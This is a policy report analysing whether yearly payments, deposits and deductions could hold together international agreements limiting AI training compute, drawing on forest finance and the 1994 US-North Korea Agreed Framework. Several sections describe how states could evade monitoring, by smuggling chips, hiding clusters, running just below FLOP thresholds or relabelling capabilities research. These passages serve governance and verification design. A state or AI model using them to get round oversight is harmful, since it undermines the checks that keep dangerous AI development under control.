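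The biggest difference between the Facility and the Ugandan trial may be who joins. Uganda was losing 2.7 percent of its forest a year when the researchers planned their trial, more than five times the Facility's limit of 0.5 percent, so it would not have qualified for payment. The trial succeeded where clearing was fast and participants would otherwise have been no less likely to clear forest than their neighbours. The Facility would admit only countries where clearing is already slow, and those that expect to keep it slow have the most to gain from joining. The researchers calculated that the payments in Uganda would have saved nothing if the only people who joined were those who would have kept their forest anyway. The Facility would save forest if it stopped clearing from rising in countries where it is now slow, or if it persuaded countries just above the limit to clear less.

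## What an AI agreement could pay for under this design

The Facility would mostly attract countries that already clear little forest, and an AI agreement that paid for restraint would have the same problem. A state with few chips and no plans for a very large training run (the computation that produces a new AI model) would sign at once. The payment also has to be large enough to attract a state with many chips, without giving it a reason to buy more.

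### Offers to states that accept limits

Most proposals for AI agreements would offer states technology in return for accepting limits. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) describes four possible institutions, two of them modelled on nuclear inspections and the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. He names access to advanced chips as a key incentive for taking part in any of the four. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, also suggests that sharing AI resources could persuade states with less advanced AI to join.

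*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists three things leading states could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money from AI profits or taxes. Leading states could make these benefits conditional on joining a safety agreement, much as the United States offered peaceful nuclear technology under its "Atoms for Peace" programme. The report also suggests that a credible promise of shared benefits might persuade a lagging state to cut its AI investment, because it could gain more from a share than from a risky race.

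This last idea comes closest to paying for restraint. But it resembles REDD+ more than the Facility, because someone would have to judge how much the lagging state would otherwise have invested. Dennis and colleagues also cite models in which sharing technology makes a race worse. Sharing narrows the gap between states, so a state that would have stayed out of the race sees a chance of winning. Money narrows the gap less directly, though a government can spend it on chips.

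The most detailed draft treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips carry out, and would require approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would have to be at a site that the state had declared to a technical body.

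Scher and colleagues would offer security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to states that join, and would deny chips to those that don't. As with a forest payment, a state would keep this access only while it complied, but the access would not rise or fall with the state's conduct as the payment does. They discuss money only for the coalition's budget and for compensating American owners whose chips the government takes over.

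In 2026 the debate turned to "pacing", or slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July, recommends a verified deal between the United States and China. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two members of the same group, calls for AI companies to publish audited accounts of how they use their computing power and to devote no more than 15 percent of it to making models more capable. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If so, the two need assurance about each other more than they need money, and payments would matter mainly to other states.

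None of these proposals includes a yearly payment to states for continued restraint, calculated from a unit, a rate and deductions. What follows is therefore this report's own analysis of how such a payment might work.

### Why a baseline would work badly

An AI version of REDD+ would pay a state for not doing training runs it would otherwise have done. A forest baseline is an average over hundreds of thousands of cleared hectares, so it gives some idea of how much will be cleared the following year. Very large training runs are much rarer. If a state did two a year on average, at random times, it would do none in about 14 percent of years. If it averaged one every two years, that would rise to about 61 percent. A year without a run is therefore weak evidence that the state held back.

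A baseline averaged from past years would also be too low for any state whose AI industry was growing. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. A country that had trained none of them might still be about to train its first. A baseline that allowed for growth would be a forecast, and the state that supplied the forecast would gain by exaggerating it.

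A country can't claim it was going to clear more forest than it has, but there is no such limit on the AI projects it can claim to have planned. For the cost of hiring a few consultants, a government could announce a national AI programme, reserve a site and draw up plans for ten very large training runs, then ask for payment to drop them.

Sincere plans would be almost as hard to price. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that "bridge powers", countries outside the United States and China with some AI capacity, could pool their computing infrastructure and produce frontier models within a few years. Keeping up after that would probably take much more investment, and an assessor would have to guess whether a dozen parliaments would vote for the money. The group could strengthen its claim by ordering chips, but that would also bring a real training run closer.

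Under the five-year reset that carbon programmes use, the payments would also stop once a state had gone five years without a large run. By then it would probably have better chips and methods than when it started, so it could resume more easily.

The Facility avoids most of this by giving every country the same benchmark, which no government can raise by announcing a plan. An AI agreement could copy this approach if its designers found something to count in place of hectares.

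### Monitored chips

Chips are the most obvious thing to pay for. The agreement could pay a yearly amount for each chip in a declared site under inspection, using speed to convert different types of chips into "H100-equivalents".

Inspectors could check the number fairly well. Under the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, each state would submit a register of its large clusters, with locations and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could compare the registers with the makers' sales records.

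Paying for each monitored chip would encourage governments to buy more chips, since each one would add to their income. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each. If the agreement paid $4,000 a year per chip, five years of payments would cover nearly two-thirds of the purchase price, and the owner could still rent the chip out for permitted uses.

A country can build a data centre much faster than it can grow old forest. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on how such agreements might end, Finke (2026) notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. If a state bought chips to earn the payment, it could use all of them for a forbidden run on the day it left the agreement.

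Owners would also have reason to keep broken chips. Scher and colleagues would count a broken chip as working until the technical body had certified its destruction. That rule makes sense when declaring a chip is a burden, but if each chip earned $4,000 a year, its owner would have no reason to ask for the certificate.

The agreement could instead pay only for chips that a state held on some past date, much as the Facility pays only within a fixed boundary. This would remove the reward for buying more. But the countries that had bought the most chips before that date would get most of the money, and after several years the agreement would be paying for obsolete hardware. Paying owners to destroy chips would avoid both problems, but a one-time payment would give the state no continuing reason not to buy new ones.

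### Years without a large training run

The agreement could instead pay a country for each year in which nobody there trained a model above a threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. This measure is closer to the agreement's goal, and buying chips would not increase the payment.

Scher and colleagues already describe the checks for declared sites. A developer would report any run above 10²² FLOP before starting it and hand over the training code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

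Finding an undeclared run would be much harder than finding a cleared hectare on a satellite image. By their estimate, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so they would take about two years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred H100s, which would cost about $3 million and fit into thirteen servers, could do it in four months.

A state could also collect the payment without breaking the rule. Its developers could make many runs just below the threshold, or continue training an existing model. To restrict the second method, Scher and colleagues set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that predate the agreement. Developers could also train in a country that had not joined.

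Preparation is harder to prevent. Finke warns that developers who were confident a limit would lapse could use the wait to prepare. A state could collect ten yearly payments while it built data centres, gathered training data and improved its methods on small runs. It could then be much closer to a dangerous model than when the payments began, whereas a forest is no closer to being cleared after standing for ten more years.

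The unit is also very coarse. A state would lose its whole payment for the year after one forbidden run, so it would lose nothing more for a second run that year.

### When a cap on compute stops measuring restraint

A threshold in FLOP limits the amount of arithmetic in a training run, but the danger depends on what the finished model can do. Better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same arithmetic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, says that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

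Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to two of their limits. The middle column gives the FLOP that developers would have needed at signing to match a run at the cap. The last column gives the size at which an unmonitored cluster would be as harmless as 16 chips were at signing.

| Years after signing | What a run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth | Safe unmonitored cluster, in H100s |
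|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 0.6 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 0.07 |

A state that kept every run below the cap would collect its full payment each year. After five years, still under the cap, it could train models that would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at signing, more than most of the 2026 Claude models used. The state would be like a country whose thinned forest still counts as standing. By the third year, a single unmonitored H100 would be more dangerous than the 16 the agreement originally allowed were at signing.

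In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's figures "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the figures apply to most of the Claude models released that year, and that the largest may have used more compute. The correction is fair, but it helps the case for a compute cap only a little, because some of the models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP also advanced the frontier.

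The threefold rate may be too fast for developers who can't make large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large runs much more than small ones. In a made-up example, one technique makes a 10²⁰ FLOP run 1.1 times as efficient and a 10²⁵ FLOP run four times as efficient. Developers held below 10²⁴ FLOP would miss part of these gains. Davidson thinks the effect is small, but was asking a different question, whether AI research could speed itself up without more compute.

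AI research also uses compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for it. A limit on all the compute that goes into AI research would therefore slow algorithmic progress more than a cap on the size of single runs. Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict the research itself, noting that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it. Governments could try to enforce such a restriction through interviews and whistleblowers, but it would be a poor basis for a payment because nobody could count the ideas it prevented.

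Payments could instead depend on measurements of the models. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Lower loss usually means a stronger model, so the agreement could pay a state whose developers kept their models' loss above an agreed floor.

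Kaplan sees three drawbacks in a floor on loss. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. Developers can shift the loss by changing how they train or test. It would also lead them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capabilities, so a state could have been paid in full through all three releases. Kaplan would combine several measures, which would make the payment harder to game but give the parties more results to dispute.

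### Inspected data centres

A data centre, like a forest and unlike a chip, is large, fixed in place and hard to hide. In their summary of the AI Futures Project's plan, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare. They put the cost of verification at 0.1 to 1 percent of the cost of each new centre, or $10 million to $100 million for a $10 billion centre.

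An agreement could afford to reimburse that cost, and probably should, but paying more would create bad incentives. If it paid per site, an owner could split one data centre into ten to collect more. Scher and colleagues want fewer, larger sites, because inspectors can watch them more easily than many small ones. If the agreement paid by the size of the site, it would again be paying states to buy chips.

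A data centre could give inspectors full access and still carry out a forbidden run, so the agreement would have to base payments on what they found there.

An agreement could pay a state whose companies stayed under the 15 percent cap on capabilities research, meaning research that makes models more capable. The accounts that Larsen and Dean propose would help verify this. A company would log every job on its chips, separate capabilities research from everything else, and adjust for the speed of different chips. An independent auditor would check the result. In their example of a company before any limit, capabilities research takes 64 percent of compute.

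Companies would then have a reason to label capabilities research as safety work. Larsen and Dean admit that the boundary is hard to define, with many edge cases, and suggest that AI systems and people sort the jobs together. A cap set as a share of a company's chips also rises as the company adds chips. At 15 percent, a company with 100,000 chips could use 15,000 for capabilities research, and if it doubled its fleet, it could use 30,000. The agreement would need to limit the number of chips as well as the share.

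Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits of this kind. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The company would be inviting these evaluators itself. Under a paid agreement, evaluators would have to answer to the other parties, because the company's home state would lose money if they found a breach.

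### A fixed sum less deductions

Under the last candidate, each party would start the year with a fixed sum and lose part of it for everything inspectors could not account for. Examples include a chip that appears in the seller's records but not in the state's register, or an undeclared cluster that a whistleblower reported. Inspectors would also look for undeclared runs, and a state that refused an inspection would lose money too.

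Under this rule, a state would earn nothing by buying declared chips or by dropping a plan it never had. A party could cheat only by hiding things, for example by smuggling chips through a third country, reporting working chips as broken, or making its own chips outside the supply chain that inspectors follow. A rival could exaggerate its intelligence about another party to cost that party money, so the agreement would need rules on what counts as proof.

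The deductions would also have to be automatic. In the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues, the United States and China are the first members of an executive council that acts by consensus, and each can veto the technical body's decisions. If that council voted on deductions, either country could block any deduction from its own payments.

The size of the payment would be the hardest point to negotiate. An equal payment to every country would be trivial for the United States and enormous for a small island state. A payment that rose with the number of chips would reward countries for buying them. Negotiators could base it on each country's population or national income in some past year, which nobody could change afterwards. But a populous country with no AI industry would then receive a large payment for not doing something it could not have done. Paying to protect a remote valley that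 nobody was going to log has the same problem. Negotiators could reduce this problem only by judging each country's prospects, which would bring back the baseline.

### A payment schedule with invented numbers

The sums and limits in this example are invented. The price and speed of the chips come from the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues. The agreement has four rules:

- Each of two similar parties can earn $400 million a year, divided into 100,000 units of $4,000.
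- Every chip that inspectors can't account for cancels 100 units, or $400,000.
- A party with more than 500 unaccounted chips in a year receives nothing for that year.
- A party that inspectors catch making a run above 10²⁴ FLOP receives nothing for that year and the next two.

Payment = $4,000 × (100,000 − 100 × unaccounted chips)

This example applies the lower band of the forest formula to chips instead of cleared hectares. Party A declares all of its 60,000 chips. Inspectors still fail to trace a few each year, because shipments go missing and clerks mistype serial numbers. Party B declares the same number and has the same ordinary errors, but in year 1 it smuggles in 400 more chips and uses them to train a forbidden model. The training takes 29 days at full speed. Inspectors find 100 of the smuggled chips in year 2 and the other 300 in year 3, and B has to register them. In year 4 a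 whistleblower proves that the training run took place.

| Year | A: unaccounted chips | A: payment | B: unaccounted chips | B: payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $384 million | 40 | $384 million |
| 2 | 60 | $376 million | 160 | $336 million |
| 3 | 30 | $388 million | 330 | $268 million |
| 4 | 30 | $388 million | 30, and a proven run | $0 |
| Total | | $1,536 million | | $988 million |

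By the end of year 4, cheating has cost B $548 million, and B will also receive nothing in years 5 and 6. The 400 chips cost about $12.5 million. The deduction for each chip is about 13 times its price, so even if inspectors found only one hidden chip in ten, the average deduction per hidden chip would exceed the price.

B was still paid in full for the year in which it made the run. The agreement could fix this by holding each payment for three years. It would then still have B's first three payments when the whistleblower came forward, and could keep all $988 million. A would also wait three years for its money, which at a 5 percent discount rate would make each payment worth about 14 percent less.

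The schedule would be unfair to large honest parties. In year 1, A is missing 40 chips, or one in every 1,500. An equally careful party with 6 million chips would be missing 4,000, eight times the cut-off, and would be paid nothing.

Its government would ask for a cut-off set as a share of declared chips, but a party could lower its hidden share by declaring more chips. A party that hid 600 chips beside 60,000 declared ones could halve its hidden share from 1 percent by buying and declaring another 60,000. Scher and colleagues make a related point about monitoring, that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their proportion. It would be better to keep the cut-off as a number and require large owners to keep much better records, perhaps with a transition period in which they lost money for errors but were not cut off.

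Better algorithms would be a bigger problem than bad records. If each hidden chip became three times as useful every year, the agreement would have to triple the deduction and divide the cut-off by three each year to keep pace. In year 4 the deduction would be $10.8 million per chip and the cut-off would be 18 chips. A would have 30 unaccounted chips that year, so it would receive nothing even though it had never hidden any.

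The parties could slow this by restricting research, or delay it by improving their inventories until they lost almost no chips. If they did neither, after about three years they would have to choose between a schedule that punished clerical errors and one that let a party hide enough chips to matter.

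## Whether payment could hold an AI agreement together

Under the invented schedule, a party could earn $400 million a year by accounting for its chips and making no forbidden runs. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, sells that much in under eight hours. Its revenue for the quarter ending 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, or about $1.27 billion a day.

### What restraint would cost

At full size, the Facility would pay up to 74 forest countries a total of about $4 billion a year, which is what NVIDIA sells in a little over three days. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported that five technology companies would spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. The Facility's annual payments would be less than half a percent of that.

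A limit on training runs would waste only part of this spending, because the companies could keep selling their existing models. If it wasted a tenth, the loss on one year's spending would be $83 billion, about as much as the Facility would pay out in twenty years. A government would also give up any military or scientific lead it expected from stronger models, and nobody has a good way to price that.

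If every leading developer stopped at once, stopping could save them money without weakening their position against each other, because companies and governments spend heavily on AI partly to keep up with rivals. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through an example with two rival countries. Compared with a race, each gains 1.5 units from a joint pause, 0.9 from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from avoided development costs. The units are illustrative, and Gan says the values given to survival and control are not based on evidence. But if the example is roughly right, payment would matter little to the leading states. A government that trusted its rival to stop would gain by stopping even without payment, and $400 million would not persuade a government that expected its rival to cheat.

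A modest sum would have much more effect in a state with no frontier developer. Divided equally, $4 billion a year would give 74 countries $54 million each, enough to buy about 1,700 H100 chips at 2025 prices. Such a state would give up almost nothing in return, but it could help an agreement last. Scher and colleagues estimate that a deal between the United States and China without global enforcement would last only until the next closest developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. Other states could delay that catch-up by registering the chips on their territory, admitting inspectors and refusing to host developers who wanted to escape the limits.

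There are many chips to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures showing that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The researchers attribute about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

Losing $54 million a year could deter a poor state from hosting a hidden cluster. If inspectors found one and the payments ended permanently, the loss would be worth about $1.1 billion today at a 5 percent discount rate. Even if inspectors had only a one in ten chance of finding the cluster, a developer would have to offer the state more than $108 million to take the risk, on top of about $12.5 million for 400 chips. A rich state would care less about the money and might prefer access to the best AI systems. Remote access would be safer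 to provide than chips, since the leading states could cut it off the same day and the recipient would have no hardware to misuse.

### A yearly payment and a fast breach

Forests usually disappear slowly enough for a yearly payment to work. A country that clears 200,000 of its 100 million hectares still has 99.8 percent of its forest when the satellite results arrive, and the deduction from its payment can influence what its government does next. But a single forbidden training run could do all its harm at once, and the developer could copy the finished model to any number of places.

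The largest runs take months. Epoch AI, a research group, found that frontier developers' training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile. But smaller runs can also break the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, and might miss smaller ones. A 10-megawatt site could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day and one of 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. According to Kaplan, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

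Deducting payments after a violation deters a government only if the payments it expects to lose are worth more than what it gains by cheating. Deductions are enough to deter a good deal of ordinary misconduct, such as careless registers, late reports or a ministry that ignores some smuggling. In the invented schedule, a party proven to have carried out a banned training run loses three years of payments, or $1.2 billion. A government that thought inspectors had an even chance of proving the run would expect to lose $600 million. It would go ahead if it thought that one model could put it permanently ahead of its rival.

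The stronger deterrent is the rival's ability to restart its own programme, but in Gan's model this weakens with time. One country is six months behind the other when both pause. At first, it would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. It would take 8.6 months to catch up if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. If inspectors reported only once a year, a country that began cheating just after the first report could overtake its rival more than three months before the second.

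In the example, a country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it breaks out and the other responds too late. If inspectors find the secret programme in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Let q be the chance that inspectors do not find it in time. A country does at least as well by complying if:

1.0 + 2.2q ≤ 2.5

So q can be as high as 68 percent. Inspectors need only about a one in three chance of finding the programme in time, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Inspection has to be more intensive when the window for response is shorter, and neither country will spend more on inspection than it gains from the pause. With Gan's costs, the window therefore has to be at least 6.9 months, and it shrinks to that length in month 19.

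Gan's model has no payments between the parties, but they can be added with a small change to the same inequality. The table uses a payment of 0.1, a fifteenth of what each country gains from the pause.

| Arrangement | Shortest workable window | Pause can hold until about |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 6.9 months | Month 19 |
| Leader pays follower, which keeps the money if inspectors miss its cheating | 7.0 months | Month 18 |
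| Leader pays follower through escrow, and a cheat loses the money | 6.1 months | Month 22 |
| Each country makes a deposit, and a cheat loses it | 5.7 months | Month 24 |

An ordinary payment from the leader to the follower slightly weakens an agreement, because the follower collects it whether it complies or cheats undetected, and the leader has less left to spend on inspection. If a third party instead holds the money in escrow until inspectors have had time to look, the same payment gives the follower a reason to comply. Deposits work better still. A country that complies gets its deposit back, so neither country has to cut its spending on inspection.

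In Gan's example, the pause saves each country 0.6 in development costs. If that were $300 billion, a deposit of 0.1 would be $50 billion. Between countries with equal compute, where the follower needs only 4.4 months to catch up, the deposit would have to exceed $100 billion for the agreement to start. Cheaper inspection would achieve more. Gan finds that halving its cost would extend the pause to month 32, so a government with money to spend on an AI agreement should probably spend it on inspection methods first.

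Escrow also needs a rule for parties that leave. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal. If a party could recover its deposit on leaving, it could give notice, wait four months, take the money and start training. The holder could keep the deposit for a few years after a party left, which would give inspectors time to uncover earlier cheating. To deter parties from leaving openly, the agreement would have to make any party that left early forfeit part of its deposit, and fewer governments would sign on those terms.

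### Paying for the ability to do harm

Harstad argues that conservation money can turn a forest into a hostage. The argument applies more strongly to AI, because a government could build up its AI programme within a few years to get a bigger payment.

Equal payments remove this reward, because a state would receive the same sum with a thousand chips or a million. They are also very expensive. If a leading state would accept limits for $40 billion a year, about 5 percent of what the five technology companies are spending, paying 74 states that much would cost almost $3 trillion a year. If each state received $54 million instead, the leading states would ignore the money.

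Equal payments would also not stop a party from threatening to leave. The state that could build a dangerous model fastest would gain the most by leaving, so it could ask for better terms at every renewal, and the others would have reason to agree.

The agreement could instead pay the smaller states and take deposits from the leading ones. Two leading states that each deposited $50 billion and later got it back would earn nothing, so no third state would profit by becoming dangerous enough to join them. A state that reached the frontier would stop receiving $54 million a year and would have to find a deposit. This gives it some reason to hide its progress, but a payment based on capability would give it a much stronger reason to exaggerate. Forfeited deposits should go towards inspections, because a state that stood to receive its rival's $50 billion would have a strong reason to accuse that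 rival of breaking the agreement.

### The freeze that North Korea sold

Under the 1994 Agreed Framework, the United States agreed to pay North Korea not to run a reactor that could make plutonium for bombs. The deal is the closest precedent for paying a state to keep holding back on a dangerous technology.

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994, after an 18-month crisis. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea was to freeze the operation and construction of its suspect reactors in exchange for two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. An international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would build them. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, says they were due to be finished in 2003, with a total capacity of about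 2,000 megawatts. Until the first reactor was running, North Korea would receive 150,000 tons of heavy fuel oil by October 1995 and then 500,000 tons a year.

The negotiators based the oil payment on a forecast. Under the *Agreed Framework*, published by Atomic Archive, the oil was to "offset the energy foregone due to the freeze". Only one small reactor was running, and most of the forgone energy was electricity expected from two larger ones that North Korea had not finished. The United States was therefore paying for electricity from plants that might never have worked, just as an AI agreement with a baseline would pay a government to give up training runs it had only planned.

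The plutonium freeze held for eight years. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) stayed at the Yongbyon site and confirmed that the reactor was off, and technicians sealed about 8,000 spent fuel rods in canisters. But the agreement left the reactor and the rods in North Korea, and it postponed dismantlement for at least five years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). It also put off the IAEA's demand for a special inspection of suspected waste sites, which might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had already made. The government could take the oil each year and keep the ability to restart the reactor.

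A state can also make a bomb from uranium, enriching it with centrifuges that need no reactor and fit into ordinary-looking buildings. In the Agreed Framework, North Korea had promised to take steps to carry out an earlier declaration in which both Koreas renounced enrichment. But inspectors checked only the plutonium sites, so nobody measured whether North Korea kept that promise, and the oil deliveries did not depend on it.

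In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret enrichment programme, which North Korea later denied. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November. In December, North Korea expelled the inspectors and began restarting the reactor, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Finke, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea then reprocessed the sealed rods and tested its first bomb in October 2006. KEDO gave up on the reactors the same year.

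On one account, North Korea broke the deal. It accepted oil for years while secretly pursuing a second route to a bomb, so the payments bought a partial freeze and helped support a government that was cheating. In 2010 it showed a visiting American scientist a hall of centrifuges, which suggests that American officials were right about its intentions, though not necessarily about how far it had got by 2002.

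On the other account, the United States was the first to fall short of its commitments. It had promised reactors by 2003, but builders didn't pour the first concrete until August 2002. Oil often arrived late, and Washington was slow to ease sanctions. It then stopped the oil because of a North Korean programme that was probably years from producing a bomb. As a result, it lost the freeze on a reactor and fuel rods that could supply material for several bombs within months.

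There is evidence for both accounts, and the deal had the same weakness under either one. The United States had a single payment for all of North Korea's conduct, so when it found cheating on uranium, it could only overlook the cheating or stop the oil. A smaller deduction might have punished the enrichment while keeping the inspectors at Yongbyon. But American politicians might well have refused to keep sending oil to a government they believed was cheating, and an AI agreement would face the same risk.

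AI inspectors could miss other routes in the same way. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposed AI agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on declared data centres and less on new chips and hidden sites. They expect the search for hidden sites to be the first check to fail as the computing power needed for a breach falls. An agreement that paid states for a clean record at declared sites would repeat the 1994 mistake. A better agreement would include surprise inspections elsewhere and deduct from payments separately for each kind of breach, so that one hidden cluster did not end the monitoring of everything else.

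### Where the money would come from

The Facility's sponsors chose to borrow from private investors and pay forest countries out of the returns. An AI fund that did the same would need to be far larger. At the 2.7-point spread in the February 2025 plan, paying $40 billion a year to one leading state would take a fund of about $1.5 trillion. The agreement could also reduce the fund's value in the same months that governments needed it to make the first payments. Scher and colleagues expect a halt to impose costs on financial markets, and fears about AI spending already helped to wipe about $1 trillion from the stock market in October 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

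Thresholds are more useful, but they should apply to signatures rather than money. In Gan's model, a country that pauses alone exposes itself to a rival that does not, so it makes sense for limits to take effect only when every leading state has signed. A threshold for money is much less useful. Norway's condition that sponsors reach $10 billion has left other governments waiting, and the Facility is unlikely to pay any country before 2028, more than two years after its launch. If AI limits were delayed that long, better algorithms would let developers do much more with the computing power the limits allow. Leading states should pay their deposits on signing, and the limits should not wait for the rest of the money.

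Yearly budgets were a weak point of the Agreed Framework. As an executive agreement, it took effect without a Senate vote, but the oil it promised North Korea needed money from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* describes Congress's role as critical to whether the Clinton administration could carry out the agreement. Many members disliked it, and they had a chance every year to cut the money. A smaller state in an AI agreement would have reason to doubt a payment that a foreign legislature could cancel after an election.

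A levy on AI chips would be more dependable, because Congress would have to pass it only once instead of voting on the money every year. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, so at that rate a 1 percent levy would raise about $4.3 billion a year, slightly more than the Facility hopes to pay. But the levy would bring in less if the agreement reduced chip sales, and governments that relied on the income might start to oppose tighter limits. The fund could reduce both problems by saving most of the levy in the first years and promising each state a fixed sum.

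### Where the design fits

Paying countries to maintain a condition would work best for those that have no frontier developer but could host another country's. Their opportunity cost is low, and $54 million a year is a substantial sum for many of them. Inspectors can check most of what the payment would buy, such as accurate registers and access to sites. Payment would also suit a promise not to build large undeclared data centres, the part of AI development that most resembles clearing a forest. Even the quickest take months to build, and Finke reports that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site will take twelve. Satellites can detect such a site long before anyone trains a model there, so a government that started building could lose a payment while it still had time to stop.

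Payment would work worst for a leading state two years into a pause. By then, in Gan's example, its rival has less than six months to respond to a secret programme. Better algorithms may have made the cluster the leading state needs too small for satellites to pick out, and it might value the resulting lead at hundreds of billions of dollars. A yearly deduction would arrive after it had finished the model, and only a very large deposit, already held by someone else, would give it a financial reason to hold back.
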